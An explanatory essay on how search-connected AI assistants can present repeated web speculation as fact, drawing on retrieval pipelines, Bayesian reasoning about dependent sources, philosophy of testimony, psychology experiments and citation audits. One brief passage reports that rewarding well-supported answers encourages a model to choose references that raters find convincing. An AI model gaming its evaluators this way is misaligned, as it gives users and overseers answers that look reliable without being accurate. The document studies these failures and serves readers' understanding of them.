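# How search-connected AI assistants can turn repeated speculation into apparent knowledge

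## How an assistant answers from web pages, and how a guess could come out as a fact

A search-connected AI assistant answers a question by searching the web, reading some of the results and writing an answer based on them, usually with links to the pages it used. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and the AI Overviews above Google's search results work this way at least some of the time. Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, because a search system retrieves text that a language model (a program that learned to compose text from a very large body of writing) then uses to generate an answer. The method lets a model answer questions about events after its training ended, and any links let readers check the answer against its sources.

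Connecting an assistant to search doesn't make the pages it reads more reliable. Many questions have answers that nobody writing publicly knows, but people write about them anyway. They guess, pass on rumours and rewrite one another. Their claims are speculation, whether or not they admit it, because they have no access to evidence that would settle the question.

In a hypothetical case, someone asks an assistant when a new device will ship, and the assistant finds ten pages. One is a forum page where a user with no inside knowledge has written "March". Six are rewrites of that post by gadget sites. Two are articles whose writers hedged by writing that the device "may" ship in March. The tenth is a notice from the maker, who has not set a date.

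That makes nine reports of March, counting each page that states the claim as one report. But seven of them trace back to one person's guess, and the maker, the only party in a position to know, has said publicly that there is no date yet. The assistant should answer that the maker has set no date and that much of the talk of March goes back to a forum post. The risk is that it will instead write "The device ships in March" and put three links after it.

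### From question to answer

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, gives the clearest public description of the steps. Claude first decides whether to search. It answers from memory when a question is about settled matters such as mathematics or basic science, and searches when the question is about news, prices, or companies and products that may have changed. So it searches mostly for information that is still changing, which is also where speculation is probably most common.

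The model then writes search queries. A single fact usually takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. Google calls its own version "query fan-out" in its guide to generative AI features for website owners. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes several simultaneous searches on herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing them. The wording of a query probably affects which pages come back, since a search for "device March launch" will tend to return pages that mention March.

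Next, a search engine ranks the pages. Google's AI features rely on the same core ranking systems as its ordinary search. For each page, Claude's search tool returns the web address, the title, the date of the site's last update and the content. It has no field for the author or for how one page is connected to another. The content may still include an author's name or a line crediting the forum, but only if the page had one and later trimming leaves it in. The date is that of the last update, not the original claim, so a rewrite from yesterday looks newer than a manufacturer's notice from last month.

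The web pages are then trimmed, which can remove important context. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* while building a test set of 458 questions with search results. For most of the questions, Google gave them titles, short snippets and sometimes dates, and the snippets often lacked the context that mattered. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seemed to contradict each other, but the full articles were about different events in the company's history. So the team fetched the full pages, split them into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and kept the passages that best matched the question.

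Selecting text by how closely its topic matches the question can separate a claim from its caveat. "The device ships in March" closely matches a question about shipping. A note at the foot of the page that the date comes from an unconfirmed post matches less well, and may be in a passage that the system discards. In recent versions of Claude's tool, the model also writes and runs a small program that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text it has available as it writes. Such a filter could keep source notes and hedges, but it could just as easily drop them, since its purpose is to keep what is relevant and reduce processing.

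*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that left out authorship and date by design. It gave OpenAI's GPT-3 model a text-only browser with commands to search, click, scroll and quote. Each time the model quoted a passage, the software stored the page title, the domain name and the extract. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and those stored references. If an extract gave "March" without qualification, the model could no longer find out who had written it or when.

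When any of these systems starts writing, it has the forum post and its six rewrites as seven extracts with seven addresses, and they look like seven separate sources unless the wording shows that they are copies. Paraphrasing can also turn "may ship" into "ships". The usual advice is to answer plainly when sources agree. Cattan and colleagues, who describe how a model should behave in several situations, recommend a "clear and direct answer without introducing alternative viewpoints or uncertainty" when the retrieved pages give equivalent answers. That is right for the sailing date of the Titanic, one of their examples. But if the search misses the maker's notice and the hedged articles, the same rule leads the system to answer "March" from the remaining pages.

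The last step is adding citations. Each of Claude's citations includes the page's address, its title and at most 150 characters of the cited text. That is enough to show that the page contains the claim, but rarely enough to show how the page's author arrived at it. Google explains in *AI features and your website* that its models look for more supporting pages while they are producing the response, so a linked page may not be one that the sentence came from.

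### Invention, misattribution and faithful repetition

Suppose the assistant answers that the device ships in May, but no page gives that date. The model invented it, which is what most people mean by hallucination. Suppose instead that it answers March but links to the maker's notice. This is misattribution, because the claim does exist on the web but the linked page doesn't support it. A reader who clicks the link will see the mismatch.

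Now suppose the assistant answers March and links to one of the gadget sites. The linked page does say March, but its author was guessing. The assistant has repeated the guess accurately, and clicking the link doesn't expose it because the page agrees with the answer.

In May 2024, soon after Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, users asked how many rocks they should eat, and an Overview treated the question as a serious one. *AI Overviews*, Google's account of the episode, blames a "data void", a topic on which little good material exists. Hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, but a geological software provider's website had republished a piece of satire about it. Google wrote that the Overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites that dealt with the question. It also wrote that Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", which seems a fair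 description of this case, since the claim was on the page, although the context that marked it as a joke had been lost. Google then made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on the use of forum posts and other user-generated content where it could mislead.

The problem is fairly new. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) points out that older retrieval systems typically drew on small, vetted databases, whereas an assistant on the open web has to do the vetting itself. Human researchers vet a document using simple cues: where it comes from, its style, and whether it refers to other reputable sources. Trimming a page can remove its references and most signs of where it came from, other than the web address.

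The standard check on these systems doesn't catch faithful repetition, and its designers didn't intend it to. Researchers call an answer grounded if the pages it cites support it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally. A statement *s*, interpreted at a time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* that the system supplies with it if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". In the paper's example, the statement is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The supplied passage gives only his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968), but the statement passes because the listener can do the subtraction.

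The answer about the device passes the same test, because "According to the gadget site, the device ships in March" is true. But the test adds the words "according to the gadget site", which the assistant left out. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They avoid judging whether a statement is factual, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on evaluating language-model applications, gives the general rule that an answer can be grounded and still incorrect if the source is wrong.

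If the only wording on a page is that the device "may ship in March", an assistant that cites the page for "the device ships in March" has also failed at grounding. A strict judge would catch this, but only by paying attention to the "may". The assistant in the invented case doesn't need the hedged articles anyway, because it can cite seven others that give the date without a hedge.

One reason to rely on groundedness is that people can measure it. Nakano and colleagues argued that it is much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is true, and that human raters agree more often when judging support. They also noted that rewarding well-supported answers encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing. WebGPT was more truthful overall than plain GPT-3 on a test built around common misconceptions. But when the researchers asked whether dreaming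 of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", while GPT-3 without the browser answered that it had no comment. The researchers gave WebGPT's answer as an example of it quoting from unreliable sources. They added that WebGPT's answers looked more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because they had citations.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tried to measure whether sources support an assistant's answers separately from whether those sources are credible. They put 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked to four assistants, split the answers into small factual statements and had a language model judge whether the cited pages supported each one. They then scored the statements again, counting only support from sources rated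 credible. GPT-5's answers scored 84.5% for groundedness in any cited source and 75.5% for groundedness in credible sources. On claims of local interest, where credible material is harder to find, the scores were 82.7% and 63.9%.

Most of that gap presumably comes from sites with a middling rating or none, rather than from disinformation. Sources with a bad rating supported only 1.4% of the statements in GPT-5's answers, and most of what all four assistants cited was credible. The stricter score can also be too lenient, because the ratings apply to whole websites. A respected outlet that rewrites a forum post still counts as credible, so the March answer could pass even the stricter score.

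### What OpenAI said in 2025

OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature, on 2 February 2025. It spends 5 to 30 minutes on a question, can work through hundreds of online sources and returns a long document with citations. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), advertised a "well-documented, verified answer", but warned under "Limitations" that the feature "may struggle with distinguishing authoritative information from rumors". It also said the feature was weak at confidence calibration (the match between how sure an answer sounds and how often such answers are right), "often failing to convey uncertainty accurately". OpenAI expected these issues to improve quickly with more usage and time.

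The warning included no numbers, so it is evidence that the developer had noticed the problem but not much evidence of its size. It also concerned a version of OpenAI's o3 model that the company has since replaced. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* covered one such change, which also let users search specific websites. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can edit the research plan before it runs, confine the search to sites they name, or give those sites more weight while searching the rest of the web. Someone asking about the device could confine the search to the maker's site. This helps people who already know whom to trust, but it doesn't show how well the model can spot a rumour unaided.

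### The charge in five claims

The charge that assistants turn repeated speculation into apparent knowledge consists of five claims, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

1. Search often returns pages whose authors did not know the answer.
2. Models count copies as confirmations, so that seven pages descending from one forum post weigh like seven witnesses.
3. Models discount weak sources too little, and give the forum user something like the hearing they give the maker.
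4. Hedges drop out on the way into the answer.
5. The finished answer hides all this. The reader sees a date and some links.

The charge depends on both the claim about search and the claim about the finished answer. If search nearly always returned informed pages, there would be little speculation to pass on. And if the answer made clear that the March date goes back to a forum post, the reader would have a rumour and its source, which is useful.

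In between, something has to make the guess look stronger than it was, and any one of the failures described in the other three claims would be enough. A model can take a single unhedged forum post at face value even if it never miscounts copies. It can rate each source sensibly but add up its small trust in seven copies of one guess as if they were independent. It can also avoid both errors and still drop a "may" from the claim. The result is worse when more than one of these failures occurs.

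Miscounting matters more than the other two in explaining the role of repetition. If models ignored copies, a guess could still come out as a fact, but repetition would do its damage mainly in the search results, where six rewrites take up six of the ten places and may push the maker's notice out of sight. A model may also be right to give some weight to seven pages that agree. Their agreement supports a claim to the extent that each report could have gone wrong independently, and the amount of support it adds can then be calculated.

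## When agreement between sources is evidence

The calculation is simplest for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the device will ship in March. Suppose a site gets questions like this right with probability *r*, whichever answer is true. If the device will ship in March, the site says so with probability *r*. If it won't, the site says March anyway with probability 1 − *r*. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees "March" on the site should multiply the odds of March by the ratio of those two probabilities, *r*/(1 − *r*). (Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3.)

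Each further report multiplies the odds again. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so if *k* sites all say March and their errors are independent:

log-odds after the reports = log-odds before + *k* × log(*r*/(1 − *r*))

Two sites are independent in this sense if, whatever the true answer, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Two good sites will still agree most of the time because both are usually right, and that doesn't invalidate the calculation.

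A source with *r* = 0.65 is fairly poor, wrong about one time in three. Its report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If the odds start even, six independent reports that agree raise them to about 41 to 1, a probability of 97.6%. So a reader can be right to believe six poor, independent sources that agree, even though none deserves much trust alone.

Six copies of one report, however, raise the probability only to 65%, because the copies add no evidence to the original. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports will put the chance of error at 2.4% when it is 35%.

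At *r* = 0.5 the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the odds stay the same whether there are six reports or six thousand. This applies to people who speculate without any information about the launch, because they are as likely to say March when it is false as when it is true. Their guesses are therefore no better as evidence when they are independent than when they are copied.

When *r* is below 0.5, the logarithm is negative and agreement counts against the claim. This can happen when a question has a tempting wrong answer. If 60% of the people who try the question give that answer, *r* is 0.4, and six people who独立ly give it lower its probability from 50% to about 8%. Dependence weakens this effect too. If six gadget writers all infer a March launch from the month of last year's launch, and that inference is right only 40% of the time because the maker keeps changing its schedule,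 their agreement lowers the chance of March only to 40%, because they all rely on the same inference. A reader who doesn't know that the cue is misleading will count their agreement in favour of March.

The 0.5 threshold applies to yes-or-no questions. If a launch is equally likely in any of twelve months, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong months, a source that is right only 20% of the time is still useful, because it names March 2.75 times as often when the correct month is March as when it is June. But mistakes about launch dates probably don't spread evenly, because rumours tend to settle on one month.

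### How many independent reports a set of copies is worth

Most sets of web pages are neither fully independent nor perfect copies. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as some smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote the 1985 result for the simplest case:

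effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

Here *k* is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Averaging *k* independent estimates divides the variance of the error by *k*. When the errors are correlated, averaging reduces only the part of the error that the estimates don't share, and the variance falls to [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k* times that of a single estimate. The effective number of reports is the reciprocal of that fraction.

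| Correlation ρ | 2 reports | 6 reports | 20 reports | No limit on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 20.00 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 4.17 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the correlation between reports is 0.8, six reports provide as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more reports can never raise that figure above 1.25. Even at a correlation of 0.2, six reports provide only as much evidence as three independent ones.

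The formula assumes that each report is a numerical estimate, such as a forecast of the device's price, and that the errors are normally distributed, average out to zero, and have the same variance and the same correlation for every pair. Search results can easily break the last assumption, since six rewrites of one post may have a correlation near 1 with each other and a much lower one with an article by a reporter who has separate contacts. The formula also doesn't account for a consistent bias, such as gadget sites regularly naming dates that are too early. Using it requires a value for ρ, which web pages don't supply.

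To test language models, Shao and colleagues calculated exactly how many independent reports a set of agreeing reports is worth when the claim is yes-or-no. In their set-up, a source is right with some probability, and three reports repeat what it said, each with some chance of getting it wrong. They held the reliability of any single report at 0.65 and varied the correlation between two reports being correct. With no correlation, three agreeing reports from the source are worth 3 independent ones. They are worth 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and exactly 1 at 1.

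Here too, agreement can raise a reader's confidence only so far, because more reports make it clearer what the source said but don't make the source more reliable. At a correlation of 0.3, the source in this set-up must be right about 75% of the time, so a reader who starts from even odds can't become more than about 75% confident from reports of that source alone, however many agree. Counting each source once is therefore exactly right only when the reports are perfect copies. When they are garbled, the rule discards a little evidence, because a second report helps confirm that the first relayed the source correctly.

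For the ten pages about the device, suppose we treat the question as yes or no, start from even odds, and give every report a reliability of 0.65, which is generous to the forum user. Nine independent reports of March would then make that date 99.6% likely. But seven of the nine are the forum post and its rewrites, so the post and the two hedged articles make at most three separate reports, which give 86.5%. If the hedged articles also got their date from the forum, only one report is left, and the probability is 65%. The user had no inside knowledge, so a reliability of 0.5 is more realistic, which brings the probability back to 50%.

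All of that leaves out the tenth page, the maker's notice. The notice adds a report on the other side, and it also lowers the reliability of every page that names a date, because if the maker has not set a date, there is none to leak. Counting pages would miss this second effect, even if the count allowed for copies.

### Whether someone who repeats a claim can add to it

In the sums above, the six rewrites add no evidence once the original is counted. Philosophers have argued about whether that is right. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many others take each side. Goldman considered a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that several people pass on uncritically. Goldman thought the extra believers add no evidence in either case, and gave a proof.

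Call the guru X, the follower Y and the claim H. A layperson who learns that both believe H should multiply the odds of H by two ratios. The guru's ratio is the probability that X believes H if H is true, divided by the probability that X believes it if H is false. The follower's ratio is:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Someone who adopts only 80% or 40% of the guru's opinions also adds none, provided they adopt true and false opinions at the same rate. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A site that reprints the 40% of forum posts most likely to attract clicks fits the description too, unless true posts attract more clicks than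 false ones.

On Goldman's account, a person who depends on someone else can still add evidence. A follower who hears X's reasons, looks for objections and would have rejected the claim had it been false adds some, because that follower's ratio is above 1.

A forum user who pastes the March claim into another thread without checking it would have pasted a false date just as readily, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 65%. An editor might instead make enquiries before reprinting, and so run every true claim but only half of the false ones. The editor's ratio is 1/0.5, or 2, which raises the probability from 65% to 79%. That is slightly more than a new independent report of reliability 0.65 would add, even though the editor learned of the March claim from the forum.

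An editor who only confirms that the forum post exists has not checked the date, so the likelihood ratio for March is still 1. If six editors each made a separate enquiry that doubled the odds, the probability would rise to about 99%, but if all six relied on the same phone call, the odds would double only once. Readers can seldom tell from rewritten articles which of these things happened.

In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), David Coady argued that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. His objection concerns followers who check nothing about the claim itself. According to Alves and Posselt's overview of the dispute, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Goldman held the probabilities fixed when they should change as the layperson learns who follows whom. They use Coady's example of a weather forecaster with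 sensible followers, who may be bad at forecasting the weather but still good at recognising a good forecaster.

Coady calls this ability meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, found the argument persuasive and applied it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of human-caused warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust, so the size of the majority would still be evidence for that view.

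Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Chad might check the answer, or he might check only that Beth is good at logic. Lackey calls both "autonomous" dependence and holds that either way, his agreement gives an onlooker some extra reason to accept Beth's answer. She agrees that Chad adds nothing if he merely parrots Beth, but attributes this to his irrationality, which means he isn't Beth's equal as a thinker. She therefore denies that we need a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

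A small calculation suggests that Coady and Goldman disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a reader can't tell whether the forum user is an insider, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. The post alone then makes March 70% likely. Now an editor reprints it. She knows nothing about the device but something about forum users, so she would reprint an insider every time and a guesser one time in five. Her reprint makes it more likely that the user is an insider, which raises the probability of March to 83%. A reprint by a second editor with the same skill, judging separately, raises it to 88%. More editors can't raise it above 90%, because even an insider is right only 90% of the time.

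These editors satisfy Goldman's condition even though they never looked into the date. Insiders are right more often than guessers, so an editor who favours insiders will reprint true posts more often than false ones, and her ratio is above 1. Coady's case is therefore better understood as one way to meet the condition than as a counterexample to the proof. It does count against the looser claim that dependent opinions never add anything.

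Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether the onlooker could have predicted the agreement. If we know beforehand that Chad will copy Beth whatever she writes, we learn nothing new from his answer. If he might have found her unreliable and refused to copy, his copying is informative. If we already know that he vetted her and approved, his approval supports her answer rather than his copying, and we would have just as much reason to trust her if he missed the exam.

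The same test also detects dependence between sources that haven't copied each other. In Barnett's example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, while one person, Dawn, uses its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the millions say male and Dawn says female, an onlooker should give each answer a 50% chance, because everyone who uses the strut was bound to give the same answer, so their answers together count as one. The same is true of the gadget writers who all reason from last year's launch month, even if none of them has read the others.

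Dependence between sources can also make their agreement stronger evidence. Barnett considers two students who are each right five times in six. One student's answer justifies about 83% confidence, and agreement between the two justifies 96% if their errors are independent. But if they are weak in different areas, and so rarely make the same mistake, their agreement can justify more than 96%. A reporter with contacts at a component supplier and another with contacts at a retailer might be such a pair.

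Coady (2006), in *Rumour Has It*, extended the defence of followers to rumours, calling them an important and irreplaceable source of justified belief. In the later version of the argument, as Alexandra reports it, people usually filter a rumour before passing it on because they don't want to look gullible, so implausible rumours die out while plausible ones spread. A rumour would then deserve more belief the further it had travelled, except in special circumstances.

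Alexandra objects that people filter by what seems plausible to them, which may reflect a prejudice they share. The blood libel spread widely among antisemites in medieval Europe, and its spread was no evidence for it. Alexandra accepts that Coady's claim holds in some settings. Research on workplace rumours has found that they tend to be accurate and become more so as they circulate. But the workers have a stake in the truth, some of them have relevant information, and they know which colleagues are unreliable. Few of the people repeating a launch rumour know anything about the launch, most readers don't know who they are, and a site that gets the month wrong probably loses little.

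### How well people tell copies from confirmations

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran five experiments with 240 adults in each. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four positive articles and one negative one, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same mix, but all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third group read one of each. Everyone then rated how far they agreed that the economy would continue to improve, from 0 to 100.

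The second group was 13 points more confident than the third, and only 2 points less confident than the group that had heard from four experts. But if the four articles only pass on what one expert said, the second and third groups both had one expert on each side and should have given similar ratings. The later experiments changed the material or the instructions.

| Experiment | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
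|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with sources recalled before rating | +14 | +11 |
| News articles, only participants who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

The numbers are points of confidence above that of the group that read one article on each side. Participants picked out the cited sources at well above chance, so inattention doesn't explain the differences. In the essay experiment, the positive essays all contained the same six facts, so extra information doesn't explain the result either.

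Before reading, participants in the fourth experiment said whether, in principle, articles that agree are more believable when they cite different sources or the same one. Half chose different sources, 16% chose the same source and 33% saw no difference. Those who chose different sources, the textbook answer, still gained 14 points of confidence from four articles with one source. This was 6 points less than the gain from articles citing different sources. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest real discount for shared sources. In the third experiment, such a discount did appear when the researchers removed the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

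Participants may have had some excuse because, as Yousif and colleagues point out, readers might assume that journalists only quote an expert they have found to be good. Coady makes the same argument about followers. The excuse is weaker for the student essays, though students may also have picked the most persuasive source. There is also reason to expect a small gap between four economists and one, because economists work from much the same public data. At a correlation of 0.8, four of them provide only as much evidence as 1.18 independent ones. But in that case both groups should have stayed close to the third, and both rose by more than ten points.

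The bear experiment shows that people can do much better. Its sources were students who said they had or hadn't seen a bear on a school campus. Four articles quoting the same student raised confidence by only 4 points, which was not a significant increase, compared with 23 points when the articles quoted four students. It is easy to see that repeated quotes from one student still rest on one person's observation. Yousif and colleagues conclude that the illusion is strongest for claims that are relatively hard to know. A product's launch date is probably such a claim, at least for readers who don't consider who could have seen the schedule.

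Yousif and colleagues call agreement that comes from a single source "false consensus". Psychologists use "false consensus effect" for something unrelated, which Clearer Thinking's *False Consensus Effect* (2020) defines as a tendency to overestimate how many other people share one's own views. The illusion of consensus, by contrast, is a mistake about how much people's agreement proves.

Economists have studied the same error under the name correlation neglect. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which people estimated an unknown quantity from several messages. The messages contained overlapping information in one version of the task but not the other. Each task had a correct numerical answer, so it was clear what participants ought to have believed. The researchers summarized each person's estimates with a number, χ, which is 0 for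 someone who fully allows for the overlap and 1 for someone who ignores it.

With 47 people in each group, the median was 0.68 for overlapping messages and 0.05 for separate ones. When Enke and Zimmermann raised the stakes, average earnings in the overlapping version rose from about 10 euros to 19, but the median fell only to 0.65. Making the problem simpler brought the median down to 0.00, though individuals still varied widely, so not everyone got it right.

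*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* argues that most participants could do the arithmetic but approached the problem in the wrong way once it became moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the overlap and the independent pieces of information underneath had large effects on what they believed. This fits the bear experiment, in which the single witness was hard to miss. It fits less well with the Japan experiment that had people recall the sources first, because most of the illusion remained. Perhaps people need to recognize that a source is the only evidence, as well as remember its name.

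On controversies they already know, such as climate change, people seem to give too little weight to what very large numbers of others think. But the overcounting results mostly concern unfamiliar questions and a handful of sources, and someone looking up a launch date is usually in that situation too.

Repetition can make a claim more believable even when nobody is weighing sources. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 statements and asked how sure they were that each one was true or false. The statements covered topics including politics, sport and the arts, and sounded plausible, but few college students would have known whether they were true. Some of the statements appeared in all three sessions, which were held two weeks apart. People's ratings of the repeated statements moved towards "true" over the sessions,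 whether the statements were true or false.

Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. It differs from correlation neglect because the participants had simply encountered the sentence before and had no separate sources to miscount. Later experiments found the effect whether repetitions were minutes or months apart, and even when a statement first appeared with a qualifier that cast doubt on it. Telling people that the statements came from an unreliable source did not eliminate the effect either.

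## What search puts in front of the model

The first of the five claims is that search often returns pages whose authors did not know the answer. Testing this directly would require finding out how each page's author got the information. Researchers have instead rated websites, types of publication or visible features of a page, all of which can be poor guides to what an author knew.

### Which pages assistants cite

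Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 7,583 of them and typically cited eight pages. The researchers rated the sources using PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and crowd ratings of news websites. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The websites in the Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for all the ordinary results on the same first pages. This is partly because half of the ordinary results, but only 14% of the pages in the Overviews, were on platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, where anyone can post.

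On average, almost 30% of the domains that an Overview cited did not appear on the first page of results, which makes it harder to see how Google chooses its sources. The sources from outside the first page scored slightly higher on average than those on it (0.757 compared with 0.724), so their absence from that page doesn't suggest they are worse.

How Overviews compare with ordinary search depends on how far down the page a person reads.

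| Ordinary results included | Average score of Overview sources | Average score of ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The middle column changes because each row covers only the searches that had a rated link on both sides of the comparison.) Overviews draw on better websites than those lower on the page, which many people never reach, but on slightly worse ones than the first three results.

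These figures are reassuring, but they come from popular searches. About half were about sport, where thousands of people watched the event and the result is on record. Xu and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent rarer searches. PC1 also had no score for about 40% of the pages in the Overviews.

A well-rated website may not have the answer either. One Overview in the audit gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. One of its sources gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and another gave the show's average length, but none gave an end time for 2026.

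On health questions, the pages that Overviews cited scored slightly worse for quality than ordinary search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and compared the pages cited in each Overview with the first five ordinary results. It scored individual pages using two established checklists for health information, which cover items such as a qualified author, references, a date and a disclosure of funding. The ordinary results did better on four of the six measures, though the differences were small. They also included more pages from academic health systems and government services, while the Overviews cited more commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline.

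Agnoli and colleagues point out that the earlier audit, which had a more favourable result, used a coarser measure that rated only domains. The choice of comparison probably matters too, since the Overviews in that audit also had no advantage over the first five results.

The checklists predicted very little about the answers. When the researchers graded the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, the scores correlated with the two checklists at only −0.05 and 0.10. One explanation they consider is that the Overviews depend more on what the model learned in training than on the pages they cite. But a page can also name its author and list its references without containing what the patient needed to know.

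The sources look weaker when questions need expert knowledge and companies have something to sell. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) chose 28 communities of that kind on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and put 11,200 of their questions to ten models from five providers. Of the 761,495 citations they could check, 29.2% were to blogs and social media, 21.1% to company pages, 17.5% to official institutions and 8.8% to research. These figures probably understate the share of forum pages, because forums often blocked the software that collected the pages.

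An assistant can cite many blogs without citing many guesses. For example, the engineer who wrote a program may explain its faults only on a personal blog. Seo and colleagues partly account for this by scoring each type of publication separately for ten subject areas, with specialists checking the scores. A personal blog can be rated suitable for an everyday cooking question but unsuitable for a medical one. By this standard, 27.1% of the citations were to unsuitable types of source, and the rate was nearly twice as high on high-stakes subjects, such as health and money, as on others.

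Even this finer measure can't separate people who know from people who don't. In the launch-date example, the maker's notice is a company page, but a shop's page with a date made up to attract early orders might be one too. Both would get the same score, although only the maker is in a position to know the date.

The share of unsuitable citations varied widely between assistants. It was 8.0% for GPT-5, which took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, and 30.1% for Claude Haiku, which took 31.8% from blogs. Models from the same provider had similar citation patterns, which suggests that the search system behind a model matters more than the model's own judgement. The unsuitable share also rose from 22% to 31% as the number of citations in an answer grew, so reading more pages may add more reports without adding more knowledgeable sources.

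Vykopal and colleagues tested four assistants on subjects that attract misinformation, using 100 debunked claims. They rated the cited websites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades outlets on their factual record. Among sources with a rating, the credible share was 86% for Perplexity, 80% for Qwen Chat, 75% for GPT-4o and 71% for GPT-5. Between 0.7% and 2.3% had a bad rating, and most of the rest had a mixed one. But GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity about six, so GPT-5 had more chances to cite a bad one. At least one disinformation site appeared in 15% of GPT-5's conversations and 3.5% of Perplexity's.

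When GPT-5 spent longer reasoning, its credible share rose from 70% to 86% and its bad share fell from 2.2% to 0.4%.

Debunked claims, however, are easier for a search-connected assistant to handle than they look, because somebody has already investigated them. About a quarter of GPT-5's citations were to fact-checking organisations. A rumour about next year's phone is seldom fact-checked, and often no outsider could check it.

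So outright disinformation is a small part of what these assistants read, and on well-covered subjects most of their sources are respectable. None of the four audits shows how often the claims on respectable pages were guesses.

### Answering from the snippet

Search engines return a short extract, or snippet, with each result. Some models answer from the snippets without opening the pages, which limits how much a good page can help. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied this in *Retrieved but Not Read*, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended.

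In one test, set on 8 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Rating sources by website would not have caught the error, because a company's own site would rate highly as a source on who runs the company.

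With OpenAI's own search, Luna opened no pages in 53.6% of the tests in which it searched. The rate fell to 9.9% when the researchers gave Luna their own tools and a fixed list of ten results. Across all seven model configurations that used the fixed list, the rate ranged from 2.6% to 76%. How often a model searches without opening a page therefore seems to depend on both the model and the software around it.

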